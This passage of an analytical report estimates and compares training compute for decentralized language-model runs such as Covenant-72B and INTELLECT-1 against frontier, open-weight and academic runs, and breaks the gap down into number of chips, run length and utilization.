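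Adding parameters was also easier on the network. In DiLoCo and similar methods, the computation per token and the size of each update both grow in proportion to the size of a dense model. A bigger model therefore doesn't make slow links a worse bottleneck, provided every participant has enough memory to hold it. Training on more text requires more participants or more time. At Covenant-72B's pace of about 200 million tokens every 21 minutes, 18 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 years. Even 1.1 trillion tokens took a longer schedule than planned, which included 13,500 steps at a constant learning rate, according to *Covenant-72B*.

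### Why do frontier developers train far past 20 tokens per parameter?

The rule of 20 gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterward. Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, so processing T tokens over its lifetime takes 2NT operations, compared with 6ND for training. The two are equal when T = 3D. Covenant-72B would reach that point after 3.3 trillion tokens, which a popular chatbot could process quickly.

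A company with many users therefore prefers a smaller model trained on much more text. Training it costs more than reaching the same quality requires, but the company recovers the money because each answer is cheaper to produce. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 per parameter.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, did this deliberately with Snowball, a model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. The project trained it on 10 trillion tokens, or 5,000 per active parameter. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the base model beat the project's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on that model's own set of tests, with a tenth of the training compute. Processing each token also takes about a sixteenth as much compute. Marin made the comparison itself. Its architecture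 had also improved since the earlier model, so the extra text can't explain all of the improvement.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, close to the optimum of about 40 that Meta's own experiments found for a run of that size. It would count as overtrained under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but the best ratio depends on the data and the scale, and 20 is only a rough guide.

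For mixture-of-experts models, the optimal ratio is probably much higher. The outside analyst who made the informal estimate for Mythos 5 puts it at about 120 tokens per active parameter when an eighth of the parameters are active, and about 240 when a thirtieth are. These figures are rough because they combine Meta's result with a separate study of such models, but they suggest that some of the very high ratios in recent models come from this design rather than from a decision to overtrain.

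### Total parameters are a poor guide to compute

A developer can handle a very large model without doing a large training run. Brukhman calls Covenant-72B's 72 billion parameters a new headline record, but the survey by Dong and colleagues lists a 2022 system, Varuna, that handled a model almost three times as large. That model had 200 billion parameters and ran on 300 GPUs in cheap, interruptible cloud machines. Varuna showed only that the software could split up a model of that size. Training one to completion on 20 tokens per parameter would take 4.8e24 FLOP, or about four years even if all 300 GPUs were A100s at 40 percent utilization.

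Parameter counts have become harder to compare since frontier developers adopted mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. NVIDIA says frontier pretraining has converged on this design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as Covenant-72B, but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Covenant-72B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so its training took about twice as much computation per token as DeepSeek-V3's even though it has far fewer parameters in total.

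The inactive parameters in a mixture-of-experts model give it more room to store what it has learned, so it usually performs better than a dense model with the same compute. They also make decentralized training harder, which may help explain why the record runs have all been dense.

If a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, were trained on Covenant-72B's network, each uncompressed update would be 7.4 times as large as Covenant-72B's, because all the experts change during a round. Each token would take about a third as much computation, so participants would have to send 23 times as much data for the same amount of computation.

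Memory would be a problem even before that. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 8.6 terabytes for the larger model and 1.2 terabytes for Covenant-72B. Eight B200 chips, the minimum for a participant, have about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Participants would need larger clusters, or the developer would have to divide the experts among them.

### Marin 535B

Marin 535B-A23B has exactly those dimensions and is the clearest example of how modern developers divide their compute. The nonprofit Open Athena employs Marin's full-time engineers, and a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife donated the chips. The project has ten full-time staff, according to Hall (2026) in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. They started the run in August 2026 on Nvidia chips at the cloud company CoreWeave. The run doesn't qualify as decentralized because it used an ordinary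 data center.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the date when pretraining would end. The run finished almost four weeks early. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that pretraining ended on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 2.7e24 FLOP for an earlier plan that used slightly more tokens, 18.75 trillion. As a check, the formula gives 2.6e24 for that many tokens, and attention would add about 3 percent, which accounts for nearly all the difference.

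Marin 535B has about a third as many active parameters as Covenant-72B and saw 16 times as many tokens:

(23 ÷ 72) × (18 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 0.32 × 16.4 ≈ 5.2

The whole difference in compute therefore comes from the amount of training text, which more than makes up for the smaller number of active parameters. A small nonprofit used five times as much compute as the largest decentralized run, though it had 768 Nvidia GB200 chips.

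The run also used almost exactly as much compute as PaLM had in 2022, but with 23 times fewer active parameters and 23 times more tokens.

Marin's schedule shaped part of its design. Dial describes a plan of about 25 days to prepare, 80 days to train and 15 days in reserve, and a preference for designs that the team had already tested. The project had previously trained a model with 16 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens, about 60 per parameter, using nearly the same compute as Snowball. Developers can thus choose very different ratios with the same budget, so Marin's 780 tokens per parameter shouldn't be taken as the ratio that every frontier company uses.

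### Models whose developers publish their sizes

Most other large open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 resemble Marin 535B more than Covenant-72B. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. Thinking Machines Lab released a larger model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*.

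| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | FLOP from 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.4 | 2.5e24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8e25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3e24 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 | 4.8e24 |
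| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0e24 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3e24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | not established | – | – |
| Inkling (2026) | 975 billion | 41 billion | 45 trillion | 1,100 | 1.1e25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | not established | – | – |
| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 | 2.5e24 |

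Covenant-72B, the decentralized record, has more active parameters than any of the mixture-of-experts models in the table except Qwen3.8-Max, which NVIDIA's *GB300 NVL72* calls Alibaba's largest open-weight model. Inkling has only 57 percent as many active parameters as Covenant-72B but used 23 times as much compute, because it was trained on 41 times as many tokens.

Qwen3.8-Max could have used much more training compute than Inkling. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, the run took about 2e25 FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. The token count here is only illustrative, and Alibaba may well have used more.

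### How did each gap move?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter or token counts for their current flagship models, so the numbers that circulate are guesses. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, lists a rumored 110 billion active parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, inferred partly from the model's speed and price. The analyst who estimated Mythos 5's compute assumes 1.3 trillion for that model, about twelve times as many. The lower number is hard to reconcile with a record-sized run. A 5e26 FLOP run with 110 billion active parameters would require about 760 trillion tokens, but the same analyst assumes that at most 200 trillion unique tokens are available.

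Comparing tokens per parameter still shows which gap is larger. The token gap is larger than the parameter gap if the frontier model was trained on more tokens per parameter than the decentralized one. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 100 tokens per parameter and Llama 3.1 on 39, so the parameter gap was larger. Covenant-72B was trained on only 15, so the token gap is now larger unless today's frontier companies train on fewer than 15 tokens per active parameter.

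The sizes of the parameter and token gaps depend on the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. The next table compares Covenant-72B with the 2026 frontier, using the minimum of 5e26 FLOP for the frontier.

| Assumed tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens | Parameter gap | Token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, about the same as Llama 3.1 | 1.4 trillion | 58 trillion | 20 | 52 |
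| 120, the analyst's optimum for one-eighth active | 830 billion | 100 trillion | 12 | 91 |
| 800, about the same as Marin 535B | 320 billion | 260 trillion | 4.5 | 235 |

These token counts include text that a model generates during reinforcement learning, so they may be larger than the company's pretraining dataset. If the frontier run used 1.3e27 FLOP instead, both gaps are 1.6 times larger in every row.

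The parameter gap shrank from 90x in 2022 to about 40x in 2024 and between 4.5x and 32x in 2026. The token gap fell from about 220x in 2022 to 16x in 2024, mostly because decentralized developers moved from fine-tuning to pretraining, and has since widened to between 50x and 380x.

The 2024 figures use Llama 3.1 because Google never disclosed the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the 2026 ranges are wide. But the direction of change since 2024 is fairly clear. If the token gap had stayed at a factor of 16, a frontier run of 5e26 FLOP would have used only 17 trillion tokens and needed nearly 5 trillion active parameters. That is 3.5 tokens per parameter, a ratio developers had good reason to abandon after Chinchilla.

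## Does the answer change if other runs are counted?

Counting more decentralized runs mostly leaves the gap ratio unchanged, because the other candidates for the largest decentralized run used little compute. The ratio changes a lot only if the count includes compute from a base model that someone else pretrained, which lowers the 2026 figure from about 1,000 to 140, or companies that train across their own data centers, which removes the gap. The ratio is more sensitive to which runs count as frontier. Measured against the largest open-weight model with a published size, the gap has narrowed about eightfold since 2024.

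### DiLoCoX-107B

0G Labs points out that its 107-billion-parameter model is 48 percent larger than Covenant-72B, and says it trained the model over ordinary 1 Gbps internet connections. But the technical paper, *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reports that the run used 160 Nvidia A800 chips in 20 servers, with the links between servers limited to 1 Gbps in software to imitate a slow network. The company's press release also dates the training to July 2025, but the paper with the results came out in June. Either the company has the month wrong or it means a later run that it hasn't documented.

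The method improves on DiLoCo by splitting the model into stages, as Pluralis does. It also sends updates while the chips work on the next round, and compresses them more as training goes on. Without those changes, three sites training a 100-billion-parameter model would exchange 533 gigabytes per round. That exchange would take 71 minutes at 1 Gbps, compared with about 8 minutes of training in the paper's example.

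For the 107B test, Qi and colleagues trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. They report a speed of 3,728 tokens per second, which corresponds to

6 × 107 billion × 3,728 ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s

or about 5 percent of the chips' peak. At that speed, matching INTELLECT-1 would have taken 290 days, and matching Consilience almost four years. The paper doesn't give the number of tokens per step, so the total depends on an assumption:

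| Assumed tokens per step | Total tokens | FLOP | Time at the reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000, a single pass through the dataset | 0.1 billion | 6.6e19 | 8 hours |
| 1 million | 4 billion | 2.6e21 | 12 days |
| 10.8 million, the same as INTELLECT-1 | 43 billion | 2.8e22 | 134 days |

The last row is very unlikely. Qi and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, and one of these ran at less than a third of the speed, so it would have needed more than a year. The figure is probably between 1e20 and 1e22 FLOP, or at most about 2 percent of Covenant-72B's training compute.

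The model's final loss of 4.20 also suggests a short run. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and 4.20 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1.5 percent. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reached 4.27 in the same paper. The comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently, but a properly trained model 80 times larger should have a much lower loss.

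DiLoCoX-107B therefore doesn't hold the compute record. It could count as a record in parameters if simulated networks are included, though Varuna had already handled a larger model in 2022. It doesn't meet the four conditions for the main series because the test didn't connect separate sites over the internet.

The paper's headline speedup of 357 times is also easy to misread, because the baseline is ordinary synchronization at 1 Gbps, which managed 10.4 tokens per second, too slow to be practical for training a large model. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 418*, headlined the work as a "100b distributed training run", which is accurate about the number of parameters but suggests a much larger training effort. On its blog, 0G Labs calls Covenant a model and DiLoCoX a framework, which is a more careful description than the one in the press release.

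The public retraining that 0G Labs announced in March could still set a record. At the speed reported in the paper, though, it would take more than six years to pass Covenant-72B, so the company would need many more chips or much better links.

### Models that someone else pretrained

INTELLECT-2 shows why the main series excludes post-training. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had built on its Qwen 2.5 base, and improved it with reinforcement learning. Contributors' machines generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and validators checked that the contributors had used the right model. The network did most of the computing, but a trusted central cluster calculated all the changes to the parameters and sent out each new version. Sending it out took 14 minutes on average.

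*INTELLECT-2* doesn't give the total compute, though its details allow an estimate. Each round used 4,096 answers. At about 25 minutes per round, the two weeks of experiments had room for roughly 800 rounds. If the average answer was 10,000 tokens long, the updates took

6 × 32 billion × 4,096 × 10,000 × 800 ≈ 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

Generating the answers took about another 4.5 times as much compute, partly because the developers discarded problems that the model always solved or always failed. The total is about 3.5e22 FLOP, a little over half of INTELLECT-1's. The answer length is a guess, but even if every answer had reached the maximum of about 32,000 tokens, the total would be 1.1e23 FLOP, well below Consilience's.

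Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the base model took about

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

which is a hundred times as much as Prime Intellect's network and cluster added. Counting it would make INTELLECT-2 the largest decentralized run to date, seven times larger than Covenant-72B. The 2025 gap ratio would fall from 1,700 to about 140, almost entirely because of work that Alibaba did in its own data centers.

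Hermes 4.3 36B raises the same problem. Nous Research fine-tuned it on Psyche, in data centers linked over the open internet, from a base model that ByteDance had trained on 12 trillion tokens. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports an average speed of 144,000 tokens per second across 24 nodes. The number of fine-tuning tokens is less certain. A copy of the official model card, *Hermes 4.3 36B*, gives about 60 billion, but the card repeats much of the description of the earlier Hermes 4. Nous also says that the new run was twice as large as Hermes 4, so the true figure may be closer to 120 billion.

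The fine-tuning took 1.3e22 FLOP and about 5 days if it used 60 billion tokens, or 2.6e22 FLOP and about 10 days if it used 120 billion. Either way, ByteDance's base model accounts for 99 percent of the combined total of roughly 2.6e24 FLOP.

The Hermes run is still useful evidence about the method. Nous trained the model twice, once on Psyche and once conventionally, and found that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. Nous ran those tests itself, and a single pair of runs can't show that decentralized training is better. But the result suggests that the slower links didn't seriously harm the model in a fine-tuning run of this size.

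Counting the base model's training compute gives absurd results when the base model is large. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier model that Nous fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 405B on a central cluster of 192 chips. If Nous had done that fine-tuning on Psyche instead, the network's total under this rule would have been 3.8e25 FLOP, and Grok 4's would have been only 13 times larger. Anyone who fine-tuned Meta's model over the internet, even for an afternoon, would get the same result.

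### One company, several data centers

The largest developers already train across more than one site. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, and Google reported using several data centers for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI also lists Gemini 2.5, which Google trained in several neighboring buildings, and a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

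If runs like these count as decentralized, there is little or no gap. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was the frontier run at the end of 2024, so it would also be the largest decentralized run, and the ratio would be exactly 1. In 2025, Grok 4 used at most about four times as much compute as GPT-4.5, which may itself have been the frontier run.

Most analysts keep these runs separate because companies handle distance differently, by buying enough bandwidth for the sites to work almost as one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of private fiber and using 10 gigawatts. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange updates after every step. Each step takes almost 5 seconds of computing, and the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds if each link carries 6 million gigabits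 per second.

That is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. In one second, a 10 Gbps business internet connection could transmit the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters. Decentralized developers can't solve this problem by buying more bandwidth, so they use low-communication training.

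Existing private links are also much faster than the links internet runs use. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, says it connected two sites 52 miles apart at 111,200 Gbps, at least 27,000 times the speed of the links between INTELLECT-1's servers. The speed is plausible, but the company's description of the network as the first commercial one of its kind is a vendor's claim. SemiAnalysis described high-bandwidth fiber between Google's campuses around Omaha and another site about 50 miles away, and expected the four campuses to form a single gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. By November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* was describing networks between data centers as the next stage for clusters that had outgrown the power and space at one site.

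Ownership matters too. *Import AI 439* (Clark, 2026) says decentralized training is significant because it could let a much larger group than today's frontier companies develop capable models. A company that spreads a run over its own buildings doesn't add anyone to that group. It still needs permits, power contracts and billions of dollars, and a regulator still has one developer to deal with.

The distinction could become harder to draw. A large company could use DiLoCo, a method developed by Google DeepMind researchers, to train across distant sites without paying for so much fiber. Such a run would be technically similar to INTELLECT-1, but a large company would control it, as with GPT-4.5. The main series would include the run if the company connected its sites over the public internet, but not if it used its own fiber.

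### Core Automation and the national laboratories

Core Automation's run of November 2026 is close to that boundary. The company trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at two sites joined by a 25 Gbps link. Sending a full set of 16-bit updates for such a model over the link takes

32 billion × 16 bits ÷ 25 billion bits per second ≈ 20 seconds

compared with less than a hundredth of a second on the DriveNets link. Waiting 20 seconds after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time, so a run on this link would need low-communication training. Judged by its bandwidth, then, the run belongs with INTELLECT-1. Whether it meets the conditions depends on whether the link was an ordinary internet connection or a reserved line.

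The run's place in the ranking depends on how many tokens the model was trained on. A dense model with 32 billion parameters would need about 2.5 trillion tokens to pass Covenant-72B, more than twice as many as any decentralized run has used so far. Even 5 trillion tokens would only double the compute record, lowering the 2026 gap ratio to about 500 against Grok 4 or 1,350 against the informal estimate for Mythos 5.

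The US national laboratories train at several sites for a different reason. Some of their data are classified or otherwise can't leave the laboratory, so they use federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the changed parameters. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how three nuclear weapons laboratories continued the pretraining of Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers, with a third of the papers at each site. Researchers at three other laboratories fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on chemistry tasks, using more than 1,700 chips in four supercomputers. Over eight rounds of exchanges, the shared model's loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the shared model did better than the model from any single site.

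These projects involve separate sites and institutions, though the same federal department funds the laboratories. The main series excludes them because Meta had already pretrained the models. They were probably also small. Even if they used half a million papers of 20,000 tokens each, training the 70B model on those 10 billion tokens would take about 4e21 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

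The laboratories could do far more than that. Kotevska and colleagues report that the three weapons laboratories have since used the system on classified machines, including El Capitan, the world's second-fastest supercomputer in June 2026. El Capitan reached 1.8e18 FLOP/s in the official speed test. At that speed, it alone would need about three days to perform as many operations as Covenant-72B's training used. The test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the formats used for AI, so the actual time could be shorter. A secret federated run could therefore be larger than any known decentralized one. But most of its compute would come from a few government supercomputers, so it would be weak evidence of what the public can do over the internet.

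### Stricter definitions

Counting only completed runs excludes Consilience and raises the 2025 ratio from 1,700 to 8,300. The 2024 and 2026 ratios stay the same.

Requiring consumer graphics cards makes a much bigger difference, because Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-8B would then hold the records for 2025 and 2026. Measured against Grok 4, the ratio falls from about 300,000 to about 18,000:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 2.7 × 10^22 ≈ 18,000

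If the 2026 frontier is taken as 1.3e27 FLOP, the ratio of frontier compute to home-hardware compute falls to about 47,000, which is still a large drop. Training on home hardware is catching up quickly, but it remains far behind, and this trend is based on only two sizable runs. Pluralis supplied much of the computing for the second run from its own machines, so the gain for volunteers is smaller and may be close to zero.

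### Comparing with open-weight models

Comparing decentralized runs with open-weight models avoids much of the uncertainty about the 2026 frontier, since open-weight developers often publish the sizes of their models. The comparison may also be fairer, because most decentralized developers want to publish models that anyone can download.

At the end of 2024, the largest open-weight run was Llama 3.1 405B, and the ratio to INTELLECT-1 was 630. Among open-weight models whose developers have disclosed both parameters and tokens, Llama is still the largest in 2026. The ratio to Covenant-72B is therefore

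3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 4.75 × 10^23 ≈ 80

The gap shrank eightfold because decentralized compute grew while the compute of the largest known open-weight run did not. Open developers kept improving their models, but since they switched to mixtures of experts, most of their well-known models have taken less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

The figure of 80 is a minimum, because some recent developers haven't published their token counts. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so it would pass Llama 3.1 405B if Alibaba trained it on more than 67 trillion tokens. With 100 trillion, the ratio would be 120. Getting back to 630 would take more than 500 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth would also pass Llama 3.1 405B, with 288 billion active parameters and over 30 trillion tokens, or at least 5.2e25 FLOP. Meta announced it in 2025 but didn't release it with the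 other Llama 4 models. Including it would raise the ratio to about 110.

So the gap to open-weight models has almost certainly shrunk since 2024, unless a company has released one trained with around 3e26 FLOP without disclosing the figure. This is consistent with the finding that the gap to the frontier held steady or widened, because the largest closed runs grew about tenfold or more over the same period while the largest known open run didn't grow.

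### Comparing with public and academic groups

Universities, public research institutes and nonprofits face some of the same limits as decentralized developers, especially a lack of money for chips. Their runs are much closer in size to decentralized runs than frontier runs are, but the trend depends on which groups count as public.

The largest candidate through 2024 was Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That took 3.8e24 FLOP, 63 times as much as INTELLECT-1. Many people would see Falcon as a state-backed commercial project. Excluding it leaves runs such as BLOOM, which an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, and K2-65B, which a team that included a university in Abu Dhabi completed in 2024. These took about 3.9e23 and 5.5e23 FLOP,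 or 6 to 9 times as much as INTELLECT-1.

For 2026 the largest documented run is Apertus 70B, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 13 times as much as Covenant-72B. Marin 535B used 2.5e24 FLOP, about 5 times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap between decentralized and public runs shrank from 63 times to 13 times if Falcon is included, but grew from between 6 and 9 times to 13 times if it is excluded. Covenant-72B used more compute than BLOOM, so the largest decentralized run is now about the size of the largest public research run of 2022.

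Public groups may soon move ahead again. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes tests by EUROPA, a European consortium, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. The test model has 952 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active, and each chip processed about 1,300 tokens per second. For a group of 384 chips, that amounts to

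6 × 32.8 billion × 384 × 1,300 ≈ 9.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s

or 1.4 times the speed of the entire Covenant-72B network. JUPITER has around 24,000 such chips. If EUROPA could use ten groups of 384 at the same efficiency, it would pass the compute of Apertus in about 75 days. Hundreds of other projects share the machine, however, and the consortium has so far reported the speed of a test configuration and not a finished model.

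### The gap under each definition

The 2026 figures use Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP as the minimum for the frontier. Results using the informal estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP are in parentheses. Rows with a different comparator don't depend on either value.

| What counts | Gap at the end of 2024 | Gap in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 830 | 1,000 (2,700) | Steady or wider |
| DiLoCoX-107B admitted | 830 | 1,000 (2,700) | No change, since it used too little compute |
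| Post-training admitted, network's own compute only | 830 | 1,000 (2,700) | No change |
| Post-training admitted, base model included | 830 | 140 (370) | Shrinks, but the base models came from ordinary data centers |
| One company's linked data centers admitted | 1 | 1 to 4 against Grok 4 | No real gap, by definition |
| Core Automation's run admitted | 830 | 1,000 (2,700), or less if it used over 2.5 trillion tokens | Probably no change |
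| National laboratories admitted, known runs only | 830 | 1,000 (2,700) | No change |
| Completed runs only | 830 | 1,000 (2,700) | No change, though the 2025 gap rises to 8,300 |
| Consumer graphics cards required | no comparable run; 300,000 in 2025 | 18,000 (47,000) | Shrinks quickly, based on two runs |
| Largest open-weight model as the comparator | 630 | at least 80 | Shrinks about eightfold or somewhat less |
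| Largest public or academic run as the comparator | 63 with Falcon-180B, 6 to 9 without | 13 | Depends on whether Falcon counts |

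## Is the gap due to fewer chips, less time or lost efficiency?

The gap is mostly due to fewer chips. Llama 3.1 405B used about 350 times as many chips as INTELLECT-1 did on average, for less than twice as long and at about the same utilization. Covenant-72B probably ran longer than Llama 3.1, and on faster chips, but it had only about 135 of them. Models also learn somewhat less per operation when training is decentralized. In 2026 this probably makes the effective gap 1.1 to 2.5 times larger than the gap in raw FLOP.

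### INTELLECT-1 and Llama 3.1 405B

The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilization. INTELLECT-1 and Llama 3.1 405B were both trained on H100s, so the peak speed per chip was the same. For each run, one of the other three factors is missing, but we can calculate it from the total FLOP.

For INTELLECT-1, the missing factor is the average number of chips. Jaghouar and colleagues report that pretraining lasted 42 days, or 3.6 million seconds, and that utilization was 36.2 percent when the machines were spread around the world. The run therefore used an average of

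6 × 10^22 ÷ (3.6 million × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.362) ≈ 46 chips

which is less than half of its peak of 112. The earlier estimate of 65 chips covers only the 25 days or so of actual computing. The figure of 46 spreads the same work over all 42 days, including stoppages.

For Llama 3.1, the missing factor is the length of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second in the main configuration. At that speed, the run needed

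3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.8 million seconds

or 67 days of uninterrupted training. Meta lost a little under 10 percent of the time to failures and maintenance, so the run probably took about 75 days. That fits with the 54-day period for which Meta published failure statistics. With the lost time included, utilization was about 36 percent.

Llama 3.1 was trained on 355 times as many chips as INTELLECT-1, for 1.8 times as long and at the same utilization. Multiplying these ratios gives the 630-fold gap in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for 91 percent of the gap and time for the other 9 percent.

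The split between chips, time and efficiency depends slightly on how Meta used its cluster. The company also lists a configuration with 8,192 chips, each running at 430 trillion operations per second. If Meta had used only that configuration, the run would have taken about 140 days, and the difference in the number of chips would still account for 80 percent of the gap.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B's developers published the number of participants and the length of each round, so here the missing factor is utilization. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round with at least eight B200s each, or about 135 chips. The last pretraining checkpoint is from round 6,190. At just over 21 minutes per round, the run took

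6,190 × 21.2 minutes ≈ 131,000 minutes

or 91 days. This is a better estimate than the 80 days calculated earlier from the token count, because it uses the actual number of rounds. It implies that an average round processed about 178 million tokens instead of 200 million.

A B200 can perform about 2.25e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit speed. (Chip makers also advertise speeds for "structured sparsity", which skips some of the multiplications. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this roughly doubles the ordinary figures, so they are the wrong ones to use here.) Utilization was therefore about

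4.75 × 10^23 ÷ (135 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 7.9 million seconds) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percent, a little over half of what INTELLECT-1 and Llama 3.1 achieved. It would be lower still if some participants brought more than the required eight chips, as *Covenant-72B* says they did.

The same paper reports a "compute utilization" of 94.5 percent, which is easy to confuse with this figure. It is the share of each round spent training, since participants trained for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for 70 seconds. But a chip can work far below its peak speed while it is training, for instance because it is waiting for data from its own memory. The two measures also differ for INTELLECT-1, whose machines spent 83 percent of the time computing in the global configuration but used only 36 percent of their peak speed.

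Slow internet links can't explain most of Covenant-72B's low utilization, since the exchanges took little time. Even within the 20-minute training period, each participant reached only about 24 percent of peak. One likely reason is that the period was fixed, so participants who finished their 30 steps early had to wait. Another is that a 72-billion-parameter model nearly fills the memory of eight B200s. That leaves little room for intermediate results, so participants may have had to calculate them twice.

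| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ INTELLECT-1 | Llama ÷ Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chips | 46 H100s | 135 B200s | 16,384 H100s | 355 | 121 |
| Peak speed per chip, FLOP/s | 9.9e14 | 2.25e15 | 9.9e14 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Length of run | 42 days | 91 days | about 75 days | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| Utilization, including lost time | 36% | 20% | 36% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Training compute, FLOP | 6.0e22 | 4.75e23 | 3.8e25 | 630 | 80 |

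Covenant-72B trained for slightly longer than Llama 3.1, and its chips were faster by a larger margin. It used less compute because it had fewer chips and, to a much smaller degree, because it used them less efficiently.

The comparison with Grok 4 is less certain, because xAI hasn't published the number of chips or the length of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. Covenant-72B took about 295,000 B200-hours, equivalent to 670,000 H100-hours at peak speed, so Grok 4 used about 370 times as much hardware time. If Grok 4's training also lasted 91 days, it used around 113,000 H100s.

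The rest of the 1,050-fold gap between Grok 4 and Covenant-72B would have to come from utilization. Grok 4's utilization would then be 57 percent, which is suspiciously high for 16-bit training. If it were 30 to 50 percent, the gap would be 550- to 920-fold.

Longer runs couldn't realistically make up for so few chips. At the average speeds they reached, INTELLECT-1's network would have needed 73 years to match Llama 3.1, while Covenant-72B's would have needed 20 years to match Llama 3.1 and about 260 to match Grok 4. Better utilization would have helped more. At Llama 3.1's utilization of 36 percent, Covenant-72B's chips would have performed about 8.7e23 operations in 91 days, cutting the gap to Grok 4 almost in half.

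### How much time the internet costs

Jaghouar and colleagues measured the cost of distance directly by comparing different arrangements of INTELLECT-1's machines:

| Location of machines | Median time per exchange | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| No exchanges (baseline) | – | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | about 36% |

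Even in the global arrangement, training would have been only about 20 percent faster without the exchanges. Covenant-72B exchanged updates more often, every 30 steps instead of every 100, but its messages were so small that it lost only 5.5 percent of its time to them, even with connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

Without low-communication training, the links between sites would have been a far more serious obstacle. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated how much bandwidth different models need. To keep chips busy half of the time, a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 126 gigabits per second between sites with ordinary data-parallel training, but only 2 with DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps. INTELLECT-1's connections ranged from 0.5 to 4 gigabits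 per second.

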